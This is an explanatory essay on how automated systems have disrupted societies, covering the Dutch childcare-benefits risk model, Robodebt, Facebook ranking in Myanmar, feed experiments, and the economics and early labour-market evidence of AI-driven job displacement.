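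AI traders may not herd more than people do. Human investors have always copied one another, and a program that gave more weight to its own information might copy less. But two programs built on the same model could independently reach the same conclusion, which would affect prices in the same way as copying. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank will have language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. The experiment aims to find out what makes the models behave similarly and whether that amplifies stress.

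International bodies have begun to act more generally. In August 2026, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) warned of a possible disorderly fall in markets and of risks from the most advanced AI. In October, the FSB published 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*).

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

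For years, the Dutch tax authority made mistaken claims that cost families their savings. Families cannot recover from such losses as quickly as a market, where prices can rebound within minutes.

The Dutch state pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and settles the exact amount later. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used a "risk classification model" to help choose which applications to check. According to *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021), the model was trained on past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and it gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1. An official examined the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation for their scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory,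 and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

A high score led only to a check, and the severe losses came from what officials did next. They read the law as "all or nothing", so a parent who had failed to document a small part of the costs could have to repay the whole year's allowance. For some families this came to tens of thousands of euros. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, often with little evidence, and so refused them an affordable payment plan. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019.

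The model selected only some of the victims. Others lost their benefits when a special anti-fraud team investigated childcare agencies it suspected and stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used them. Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents had been affected. By 2025 nearly 70,000 had applied for compensation, and the government had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. Many had fallen deep into debt, and some had lost their homes.

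In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The report blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials, and dealt far more with laws and decisions than with the risk model. The leader of the opposition Labour Party, who had been a minister during the affair, stepped down on 14 January 2021. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned the next day.

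The cabinet's resignation, the best-known part of the scandal, was a sign that political accountability still worked, though very late, more than a case of AI bringing down a government. The Netherlands held its election on schedule in March, Rutte's party won the most seats, and he became prime minister again. The scandal was a disruption for the country as a whole but closer to destabilisation for the families, because for years neither the tax authority nor the courts did their work reliably.

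The harm ended because people outside the system kept pursuing the matter. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, took up the cases of parents from one childcare agency, two members of parliament kept demanding documents, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published what they found. The tax authority could have stopped much earlier. One of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, warned managers in 2017 that the authority had treated parents unlawfully, but they did not act on her advice.

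### Robodebt, a similar failure without AI

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused a similar disaster without machine learning, which helps to show how much of the Dutch harm was due to AI. The scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, searched for benefit overpayments. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

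Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The student's yearly income is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. Averaging makes it look as though the student hid A$500 of income in every fortnight on benefits. The government asked people in this position to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before, and treated the debt as real if they did not.

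Officials had used averaging before, but usually with a person checking the facts. After they removed most of those checks, the department went from opening about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

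Robodebt affected about ten times as many people as the Dutch government has recognised as victims. In both countries officials presumed that people were cheating, made them prove their innocence and continued despite warnings. None of this required AI. In the Netherlands, AI mainly affected who came under suspicion and made that choice harder to question, because nobody could tell parents why the model had selected them. If the tax authority had chosen files at random, the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined families, though probably fewer of them would have been foreign nationals.

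The comparison offers some comfort to people who fear AI in particular, but it also shows that a government can do great harm without a very capable system. A calculation simple enough for a spreadsheet can wrongly put hundreds of thousands of people in debt. A cheap system is enough when many people depend on the state and a rule makes the system's mistakes hard to contest.

Australia's courts eventually stopped the scheme, but far too late. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so others with the same problem never heard about the ruling. Robodebt in its original form ended only in November 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court case that one woman's debt was unlawful. Robodebt caused disruption on a very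 large scale and was a long failure of one part of the state, but elections and public finances went on as usual.

### Ranking algorithms and the violence in Myanmar

Social media companies use algorithms to decide which posts each person sees first, usually by predicting which ones that person will like, share or reply to. This can favour posts that make people angry, because people often react to them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm showed about 800 users with what they would have seen in chronological order. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in chronological order, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose.

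The most serious accusation against such systems concerns Myanmar. In August 2017 the country's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a "useful instrument" for people spreading hatred, and that for most users in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet. Facebook accepted that year that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. According to Reuters, only two people reviewing posts for the company in early 2015 could speak Burmese.

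Those findings show that Facebook carried the hatred, but not how much its ranking algorithm added to it. In *The Social Atrocity*, Amnesty International (2022) argues that the algorithm added a great deal, because ranking by engagement pushed inflammatory posts to people who would not have looked for them. That is plausible, and internal company documents support the general mechanism, but nobody has measured how much difference another feed would have made in Myanmar. The army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived, and it spread propaganda through fake accounts and popular pages that could have reached many people under any ranking system.

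The severity scale fits Myanmar badly. It measures whether institutions can still do their work, but in Myanmar a powerful institution, the army, carried out the atrocities. For the Rohingya, the result was as terrible as the collapse of a state. Nothing stopped incitement from spreading on Facebook in time. The company removed the army chief's account only in August 2018, a year after the campaign began, and it also hired most of its Burmese-speaking reviewers too late.

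### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Researchers cannot repeat the events of 2017 with a different algorithm, but they can give randomly chosen people different feeds and compare the results. The largest project of this kind took place around the 2020 American election, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics design experiments on its users.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to one in time order for three months. More than 23,000 people took part on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram. On Facebook, the change raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by about two-thirds and cut uncivil posts by nearly half. Those moved to the time-ordered feed also spent much less time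 on the platforms, but their political knowledge, views on issues and dislike of the other party did not measurably change.

Related experiments had similar results. In one, with about 23,000 Facebook users, the researchers removed reshared posts from some people's feeds and left the others' feeds as they were. The people without reshares saw less political news and knew less about current events, but their opinions did not detectably change. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on eight measures of attitude. (A standard deviation describes how far people typically differ from the average, so an effect below 0.12 is small.)

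These are good experiments, and they are strong evidence against the idea that a ranked feed quickly turns ordinary Americans into extremists. But Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the "usual" feed had less misinformation than normal for part of it. The experiments also lasted only three months, and many participants had used the ranked feed for years beforehand.

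Later work on X (formerly Twitter) found larger effects. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered users' feeds without needing the company's permission. It used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic acts, and moved those posts up or down. About 1,250 people used it for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Seeing fewer such posts warmed people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by a similar amount. The researchers compare this small shift to about three years of change in the country as a whole.

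Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked feed or a time-ordered one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on several questions. For example, they became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. Their party loyalty and their dislike of the other side did not change. People who switched from the ranked feed to the time-ordered one did not move in the opposite direction, apparently because the ranked feed had led them to follow new accounts, whose posts they kept seeing.

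This asymmetry makes the Facebook results less reassuring. Those experiments mostly measured the effect of removing the algorithm for people who had already been using it. If its main effect is on whom people choose to follow, turning it off for three months would reveal little. The platforms also differ, and X in 2023 may have promoted different political content from Facebook in 2020, so none of these numbers is a reliable estimate of the effect of social media in general.

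All of these studies are also limited because they change the feeds of only a few thousand people. They cannot detect what happens when politicians and newspapers learn to write for the algorithm, since the effects reach both groups in the experiment. They also provide little evidence about the rare individuals whom a stream of hateful posts might push towards violence, which was the danger in Myanmar.

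On the available evidence, feed ranking in the United States has caused at most a mild disruption. It can shift some opinions by a few points, which might matter in a close election, but no study has traced a failed election or a paralysed court to it. Most Americans had firm party loyalties and other sources of news, which probably limited its effect. In Myanmar, by contrast, many people had come online only a few years before the violence and had little besides Facebook for checking rumours.

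## How could partial automation remove jobs faster than workers find new ones?

The trading programs of 2010 and the Dutch risk model did harm because their results were bad. AI can also put people out of work while doing exactly what its users want. Displacement, in which machines take over workers' tasks or jobs, is as old as machinery, and most displaced workers have eventually found other work. It becomes dangerous when jobs disappear faster than people can move into new ones. AI that does only part of a job can cause this, and AI that is barely worth using can be worse for workers than excellent AI.

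### The task model

Many economists analyse automation with a model developed by Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, and Pascual Restrepo. Their 2019 paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, treats production as a set of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, involves design, spinning, weaving and dyeing, as well as accounting, transport and sales. Either people or machines can do each task, and automation moves some tasks from people to machines.

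Automation can both lower and raise the demand for labour. The displacement effect lowers it because employers no longer need people for the automated task. The productivity effect raises it because cheaper production lets firms sell more, so they need more people for the tasks that machines still can't do. The productivity effect is not necessarily the larger of the two.

New tasks also raise demand for workers, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Computers took over much clerical work but created jobs in programming, database design and computer security. About half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed.

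All these forces were at work when American farms mechanised in the nineteenth century. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread, labour's share of farming income fell from 33% to 17%. Total demand for labour still rose, because economic activity moved into industry, which relied more heavily on workers and kept creating new jobs in factories and later in offices.

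New tasks have offset less of the displacement in recent decades. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that displacement reduced American labour demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced demand by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Productivity also grew more slowly, and total pay per head of population rose by 1.33% a year, compared with 2.5% in the earlier period.

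These estimates are indirect, because they count a fall in labour's share of an industry's income as displacement if changes in wages and the cost of capital cannot explain it. Weaker trade unions could also cause such a fall, so the figures may overstate the effect of automation. They are still a useful guide to speed. Even in the better decades, new tasks added less than half a per cent a year to the demand for labour.

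### So-so automation

Automation can raise demand for labour by lowering prices, but the size of this productivity effect depends on how much money the automation saves. So-so automation is just good enough to replace workers but does little to raise productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo's example is automated customer service, which replaced human staff even though customers generally consider it poor. They argue that such technologies threaten jobs more than brilliant ones do, because workers lose the whole task and lower prices create very little new demand for labour.

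A machine that is so-so in one country can be valuable in another where workers are scarce and expensive, because replacing them saves a lot of money. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this is why automation appears to have been better for workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea, whose workforces are ageing quickly, than for workers in the United States.

Acemoglu has since made a similar argument about AI in Project Syndicate's *The World Needs a Pro-Human AI Agenda*, where he warned of "the worst of all possible worlds", in which society suffers AI's job losses, misinformation and manipulation but gets none of its transformative benefits. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu estimates firms can profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term, which would raise GDP by 1% to 1.5%. He thinks that huge productivity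 gains from automation would need "something close to AGI". If he is right, AI could take jobs for a long time before it makes society much richer.

The 5% figure looks low as a measure of what the best systems of December 2026 can do. But Acemoglu was estimating what is profitable to automate, which also depends on the cost of fitting AI into a business and checking its work.

### A worked example

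Suppose a service needs 100 workers and labour is its only cost. Wages are fixed, and competition keeps the price equal to the cost per unit. AI then takes over 40% of the work, so 60 workers can produce the same amount as before.

If the AI costs 95% of what the 40 workers cost, the cost of each unit falls only to 60% + 38% = 98% of its old level, so the price falls by 2%. Suppose also that a 1% lower price raises sales by about 1%, which economists call an elasticity of 1. Sales then rise by about 2%, and the firm employs about 61 people.

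If the AI costs 5% as much as the workers it replaces, the cost of each unit falls to 60% + 2% = 62% of its original level, and the price drops by 38%. With an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total as before, so they buy 1/0.62, or about 1.61, times as much. The firm now needs 60 × 1.61, or about 97, workers. Three people lose their jobs, compared with 39 under so-so AI, although both kinds of AI do the same share of the work.

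The number of workers depends on how strongly customers respond to price. It equals 60 × p^(−e), where p is the new price as a fraction of the old one and e is the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers respond half as strongly as they would at an elasticity of 1.

| Elasticity | Workers left if AI costs 95% of the wages it replaces | Workers left if AI costs 5% |
|---|---|---|
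| 0.5 | 61 | 76 |
| 1 | 61 | 97 |
| 1.5 | 62 | 123 |

So-so AI removes nearly 40 jobs in every row, because it lowers prices by only 2%, which attracts few new customers even if they are very sensitive to price. Very cheap AI lowers prices by 38% and can remove 24 jobs or add 23, depending on how much more customers buy. People might buy much more legal advice at that discount, but few would want many more tax returns.

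So-so automation also leaves little money to help displaced workers. At an elasticity of 1, they lose about 39% of the firm's old wage bill, while customers save only 2% on what they used to buy. Even taxing away the whole saving would replace only about a twentieth of the lost wages. With very cheap AI, the saving is many times larger than the loss.

The so-so phase might be short. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall fourfold each year. At that rate, AI that cost 95% of the workers' wages today would cost about 24% after one year and 6% after two, if computing were its only cost and suppliers passed on every saving. At an elasticity of 1, employment would recover from 61 to about 86 after one year and 96 after two. But the costs of supervising AI and correcting its mistakes may fall much more slowly, and better AI would probably take over more than 40% of the work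 in the meantime.

The example leaves out several things that could make the outcome better or worse. Firms with little competition might keep the savings as profit instead of lowering the price, in which case only 60 workers would remain even if the AI were very cheap. Wages could fall, which would save some jobs but make them worse. Customers who spend less on this service can buy other things, which supports jobs elsewhere. The AI supplier also employs people and buys chips and electricity, though perhaps in another country. Most importantly, the example leaves out new tasks and how long the changes take.

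### Bottlenecks and the value of the remaining work

The example also assumes that the remaining 60% of the work is worth no more than before. More optimistic economists dispute this. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, which may expand to fill their day. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* considers when that would happen. A lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents could spend more time on a client's strategy. The service would improve and become cheaper, and more people might want it. But lawyers might also have less to do, and then firms would need fewer of them.

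The optimistic case is strongest when one poorly done task can ruin the whole product. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models this by multiplying the qualities of the tasks. If a lawyer spends five hours preparing a case and five arguing it, and each hour adds one point of quality, the service is worth 5 × 5 = 25. If AI prepares the case equally well, the lawyer can spend all ten hours on the argument. The service is then worth 5 × 10 = 50, so automating half the job has made the lawyer more valuable.

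If the AI's preparation earned only two points, the result would be 2 × 10 = 20, which is worse than using no AI. A sensible firm would keep the lawyer on both tasks. So-so automation is therefore less of a threat where quality matters this much and employers can see the difference. It is a greater threat in work such as customer service, where an employer may accept a worse result to save money.

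Exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or is already used for, can therefore be a poor forecast of job losses. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other like this. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) assumes that people keep a job until machines can do all of its core tasks. If machines can do 90% of all tasks, and each job has ten core tasks drawn at random, machines can do every task in only 0.9^10, or about 35%, of jobs, and the other 65% still need a person. This estimate is probably too optimistic for office work, because an AI system that can do nine of a clerk's tasks is more likely than average to manage the tenth.

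Work that still needs people may need far fewer of them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies human checking as the final bottleneck, which would limit growth even if AI did 99% of the work. The economy could depend on these checkers and still employ only a small number of them.

Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect of automation depends on whether the remaining tasks need more or less expertise than the old job did. Gans gives the example of an accounting clerk whose software takes over routine bookkeeping. The clerk is left with unusual cases and difficult clients, so fewer people can do the job and those who can may earn more. If AI took over the hardest part of a job instead, more people could do what was left, so employment might rise while pay fell.

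The bottleneck argument is a good reason to doubt that automating half the tasks in an economy would remove half the jobs. It is less reassuring for displaced workers, who may lack the skills for the bottleneck tasks. If they can all learn those skills quickly, they will compete with the people already doing that work and push down wages for it.

### Why speed matters

The worked example compares employment before and after automation, but it doesn't cover how long people are out of work. That depends on how quickly people lose jobs and how quickly they find new ones.

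Let s be the share of employed people who lose or leave their jobs each month, and f the share of unemployed people who find one. Unemployment is steady when the number of people becoming unemployed equals the number finding work. If u is the unemployment rate, this means s(1 − u) = fu, which gives:

u = s/(s + f)

If 1% of workers lose their jobs each month (s) and 25% of unemployed people find one (f), steady unemployment is 1/26, or 3.8%. If f falls to 15% and s stays the same, unemployment rises to 1/16, or about 6.3%, without any extra layoffs. People who lose their jobs take longer to find another, 6.7 months on average instead of four. In a labour force of 10,000, about 96 people lose jobs in the first month and only 58 find one. The gap closes as the number of unemployed people grows, and about half of the total rise happens within four months.

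The monthly rate of job loss would have to increase by two-thirds to raise unemployment by the same amount through layoffs alone. Layoff figures can therefore look good while the labour market gets much worse for anyone without a job.

The formula is accurate even though it leaves out people who enter the labour force or give up looking for work, and treats all workers as identical. *Reassessing the Ins and Outs of Unemployment* (Shimer, 2005) found a correlation of 0.99 between the formula's results and actual American unemployment. It also found that virtually all of the rise in unemployment in the recessions of 1991 and 2001 happened because unemployed people became less likely to find jobs.

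The numbers in the example are realistic, though the fall is severe. According to the San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026), the American job-finding rate was 25% in January 2026, down from 30% three years earlier. The rate fell by about 13 percentage points between 2006 and 2009, when unemployment rose from 4.4% to 9.9%. The recent decline is not mainly due to AI, since *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) attributes at most about a third of it to workers in occupations highly exposed to AI.

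Partial automation could make jobs harder to find even if AI can't do the whole of any job. A firm whose staff get more done with AI can choose not to replace people who resign. It can even stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work next year, so hiring may slow before the technology has spread far. General-purpose AI could also make it harder to switch occupations. A translator who loses work to a narrow translation program might retrain as a bookkeeper, but a language model may reduce demand for translators and bookkeepers at the same time.

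Losing the same number of jobs does much less damage if it happens slowly. Suppose AI leads employers to lay off an extra 10% of all workers, spread evenly over ten years, and the share of unemployed workers who find a job each month stays at 25%. Unemployment would rise only from 3.8% to about 4.2%. If the same layoffs happened within two years, it would reach about 5.4%. If competition for jobs also reduced the share finding work each month to 15%, unemployment would reach 8.6%.

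New tasks would help, but in the past they have arrived slowly. At the rate Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated for 1947–87, new tasks would take about two decades to offset a 10% loss in labour demand. AI might speed this up by helping people invent new products and services, but it might also learn the new tasks soon after they appear, which earlier machines could rarely do.

By itself, a rise in unemployment to 6.3% would be a disruption and not destabilisation.

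### What happens when machines can do every task

Until every task is automated, displaced workers can in principle move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how an economy might reach full automation. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task people can, and rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines take over harder tasks as computing improves.

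Partial automation raises wages at first. Machines do more of the work, workers concentrate on the remaining tasks, and those tasks become more valuable because all the others depend on them. This is the bottleneck argument applied to a whole economy. But each round of automation crowds the same number of workers into fewer tasks. Eventually labour is no longer scarce, and some people have to take work that machines can also do. Workers then earn only what it would cost to have a machine do the same job.

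Building more machines delays that point, because workers become scarcer relative to capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | They rise indefinitely, while the economy grows by about 2% a year |
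| AGI in 20 years | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in five years | Every task within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks within a few years, but never all of them | They collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

With the values that Korinek and Suh use, the collapse takes wages from about 1.4 units to a floor of 0.5, a fall of nearly two-thirds. Wages can reach that floor well before machines can do every task. Machines do 61% of tasks at the start of the simulation, and if investment added nothing to the capital stock, wages would hit the floor once machines did about 82%.

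Wages keep rising in the long run only if capital grows faster than the share of tasks left to people shrinks. In the model, capital eventually grows by 18% a year, so wages can keep rising even with very rapid automation. No advanced economy has sustained growth close to that rate. If investment grew at a more ordinary pace, much slower automation would be enough to push wages down.

When Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Society could protect wages by reserving certain jobs for people, such as judge or priest, but only if there were a great many of them.

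These simulations illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. In the model, everyone who wants a job has one, and wages adjust freely. In real economies, minimum wages and contracts stop pay from falling so far, so part of the collapse would appear as unemployment. The model also has a single typical household that owns all the capital and gains as an investor what it loses as a worker. Most real households own little capital and would suffer much more.

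Korinek and Suh, who disagree with Acemoglu and Restrepo about new tasks, think new jobs only recombine basic mental operations that people have always performed, such as reading, judging and planning. If machines could do all of those operations, they could do any new job from the day it appeared. This argument is persuasive for full automation but matters less for partial automation, because a new job may include an operation that machines still can't do.

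Other economists expect people to keep working even after AGI. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. AGI would eventually take over all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some of the supplementary work. Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo thinks much of today's work may never be important enough to automate. Wages would approach the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, and that cost could be high or low. Labour's share of national income would shrink towards zero because income from computing would grow much faster than income from work.

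### Which outcomes need AGI

A system that does 40% of the work in a particular service can cause heavy job losses there without being AGI. Unemployment could also rise for a long time without AGI if hiring slowed across many occupations at once, which general-purpose AI could cause more easily than a collection of narrow systems.

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages across the economy could collapse temporarily without AGI, but only if machines took over a large share of all work within a few years. That would require systems much closer to AGI than an automated helpline is. Wages could also collapse permanently if the tasks left to people kept shrinking faster than capital grew, but that economy would end up fully automated for practical purposes.

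Automating every human task would require AGI, and even AGI might not be enough, because most definitions of it cover only cognitive work. People could still earn a living by building houses, repairing pipes or caring for patients until robots could do those jobs too. Large numbers of displaced office workers would compete for this manual work, much as in the bout-of-automation scenario. Wages recover in that scenario because machines still cannot do some tasks while investment catches up. If AI and robots learned to do those tasks before year nine, wages would not recover.

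## What do labour-market data show so far?

If partial automation works mainly by slowing recruitment, its effects should appear first among people looking for their first jobs. American payroll records give the strongest evidence that this may be happening. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. But for workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with employment in other occupations. Economists disagree about how much of this gap AI caused, and some national surveys show almost no gap.

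### The gap among young workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could take over their tasks.

Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment in the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. These two changes produce the 19% gap, since 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. Only about half of the gap therefore comes from lost jobs, and the rest is growth that the exposed occupations missed.

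The gap can also exaggerate the harm. If a young person becomes an electrician instead of a programmer, the gap widens twice, because employment falls in an exposed occupation and rises in a less exposed one, although nobody is out of work. Such moves did not offset all the losses, since total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at these firms fell by about 2% while employment in every older age group grew.

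The gap was 15% in the data for July 2025 and has widened steadily since. It comes from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Young workers already in those occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022, and this fall was at least as large as in the least exposed occupations. Experienced workers in exposed occupations did not fall behind, so a general slump in those occupations is an unlikely explanation.

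The best clue that AI is involved comes from Anthropic's data on how people use its model Claude. In some occupations people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude (automation), and in others they mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in the first kind of occupation but not in the second. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on the automation measure. The gap was smaller for older workers. Higher interest rates or a pandemic seem unlikely to produce this pattern. But Claude's users may use AI differently from other people who use it at work.

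### Other explanations for the gap

A correlation between exposure and lost jobs does not show that AI caused the losses, because exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. For example, they employ more graduates and more people who can work from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked how much the gap shrinks when they compare occupations that are similar in these respects. The figures below compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, so they differ slightly from the 19%.

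| Adjustment | Employment growth of workers aged 22 to 25, most exposed fifth compared with least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points lower |
| Working from home | 15.2 points lower |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points lower |
| All three | 8.0 points lower, which could be chance |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate the most. If something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted estimate is better. But language models are especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so AI may have hurt graduates because of their education. Adjusting for education would then remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

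The results for less educated workers somewhat support AI as the explanation for the fall in young workers' employment. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, those most exposed to AI lost young workers while those least exposed gained them, which worse university education cannot explain. Among occupations where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall, but exposure made much less difference.

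Part of the fall in young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI only reversed a pandemic boom. These workers did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home and restaurants closed. By mid-2020, their employment had risen about 13 points from its 2018–19 level, relative to that of young workers in the least exposed jobs. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall, which undid the earlier gain, had occurred by November 2022. The other 17 came later, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have stopped at the 2018–19 level.

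That argument depends on the old level still being normal. Employ America, a policy research group, points out that recent graduates had been losing ground to other workers for years before generative AI. Shortly before the pandemic, their unemployment rate was already higher than that of the whole working-age population. In Business Journal Daily, the economist Barış Kaymak traces young graduates' shrinking advantage in finding work to about 2000. If exposed occupations were on the same long decline, some of the 17 points would have disappeared even without ChatGPT.

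The Harvard economist David Deming thinks the decline in junior hiring began about six months before ChatGPT came out, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026). He suspects remote work is the cause, since juniors are harder to train from a distance. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies had become less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment.

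Remote work explains less of the gap in the payroll data. Adjusting for it removes less than three points, and young people also lost ground in exposed jobs that must be done at a workplace, such as bank teller and receptionist. Yet Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to payrolls, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new recruits who were young, so the disagreement is partly about which data are more reliable.

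Interest rates look like a weaker explanation for the gap. Higher rates discourage hiring, and the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, only eight months before ChatGPT appeared. But the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes it. The adjustment may, however, miss how much the 2022 increases hurt software companies and other office employers, because its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods.

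### Payrolls and surveys give different answers

ADP's sample has a larger share of big firms and manufacturers, and a smaller share of shops and restaurants, than the American economy as a whole. It also leaves out firms that opened after January 2021, so it would miss young people who found work at new companies. About 30% of the records lack a job title, and the researchers filled in missing titles where they could from the same worker's other records.

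Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results from ADP payroll data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. In the ADP data, young people's employment grew 13.2 percentage points less between 2022 and 2024 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, the difference was only 2.2 points, small enough to be due to chance.

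The two sources agree closely about professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23 points in the payrolls and 21 in the survey. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing about 25 points faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Part of the disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration, which altered the survey's totals. The gap therefore looks real in white-collar industries, but the 19% figure is a poor estimate for young Americans in general.

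Unemployment figures offer even less support for an AI effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. They examined people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year because so many graduates start looking for work at once, so the summer of 2026 would have been a good time to detect a halt in junior hiring.

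Fairlie and Wu found that unemployment among young graduates did not jump in summer 2026 compared with the previous four summers. It also did not rise significantly faster than unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate excludes graduates who want a job but have not searched recently, whom the researchers call the "sidelined unemployed". Including them adds nearly two percentage points to the rate but does not produce a significant rise in 2026. The researchers did find some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that offer more remote work.

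This is the best test so far of the fear that graduates would be unable to find work in 2026. It is clear evidence against a sudden collapse, but it is less informative about a slow decline. The Stanford gap opened gradually after 2022, so some of the damage was already present in the summers that Fairlie and Wu used for comparison. The survey also includes few people in this group, so a modest rise could be hard to distinguish from random variation.

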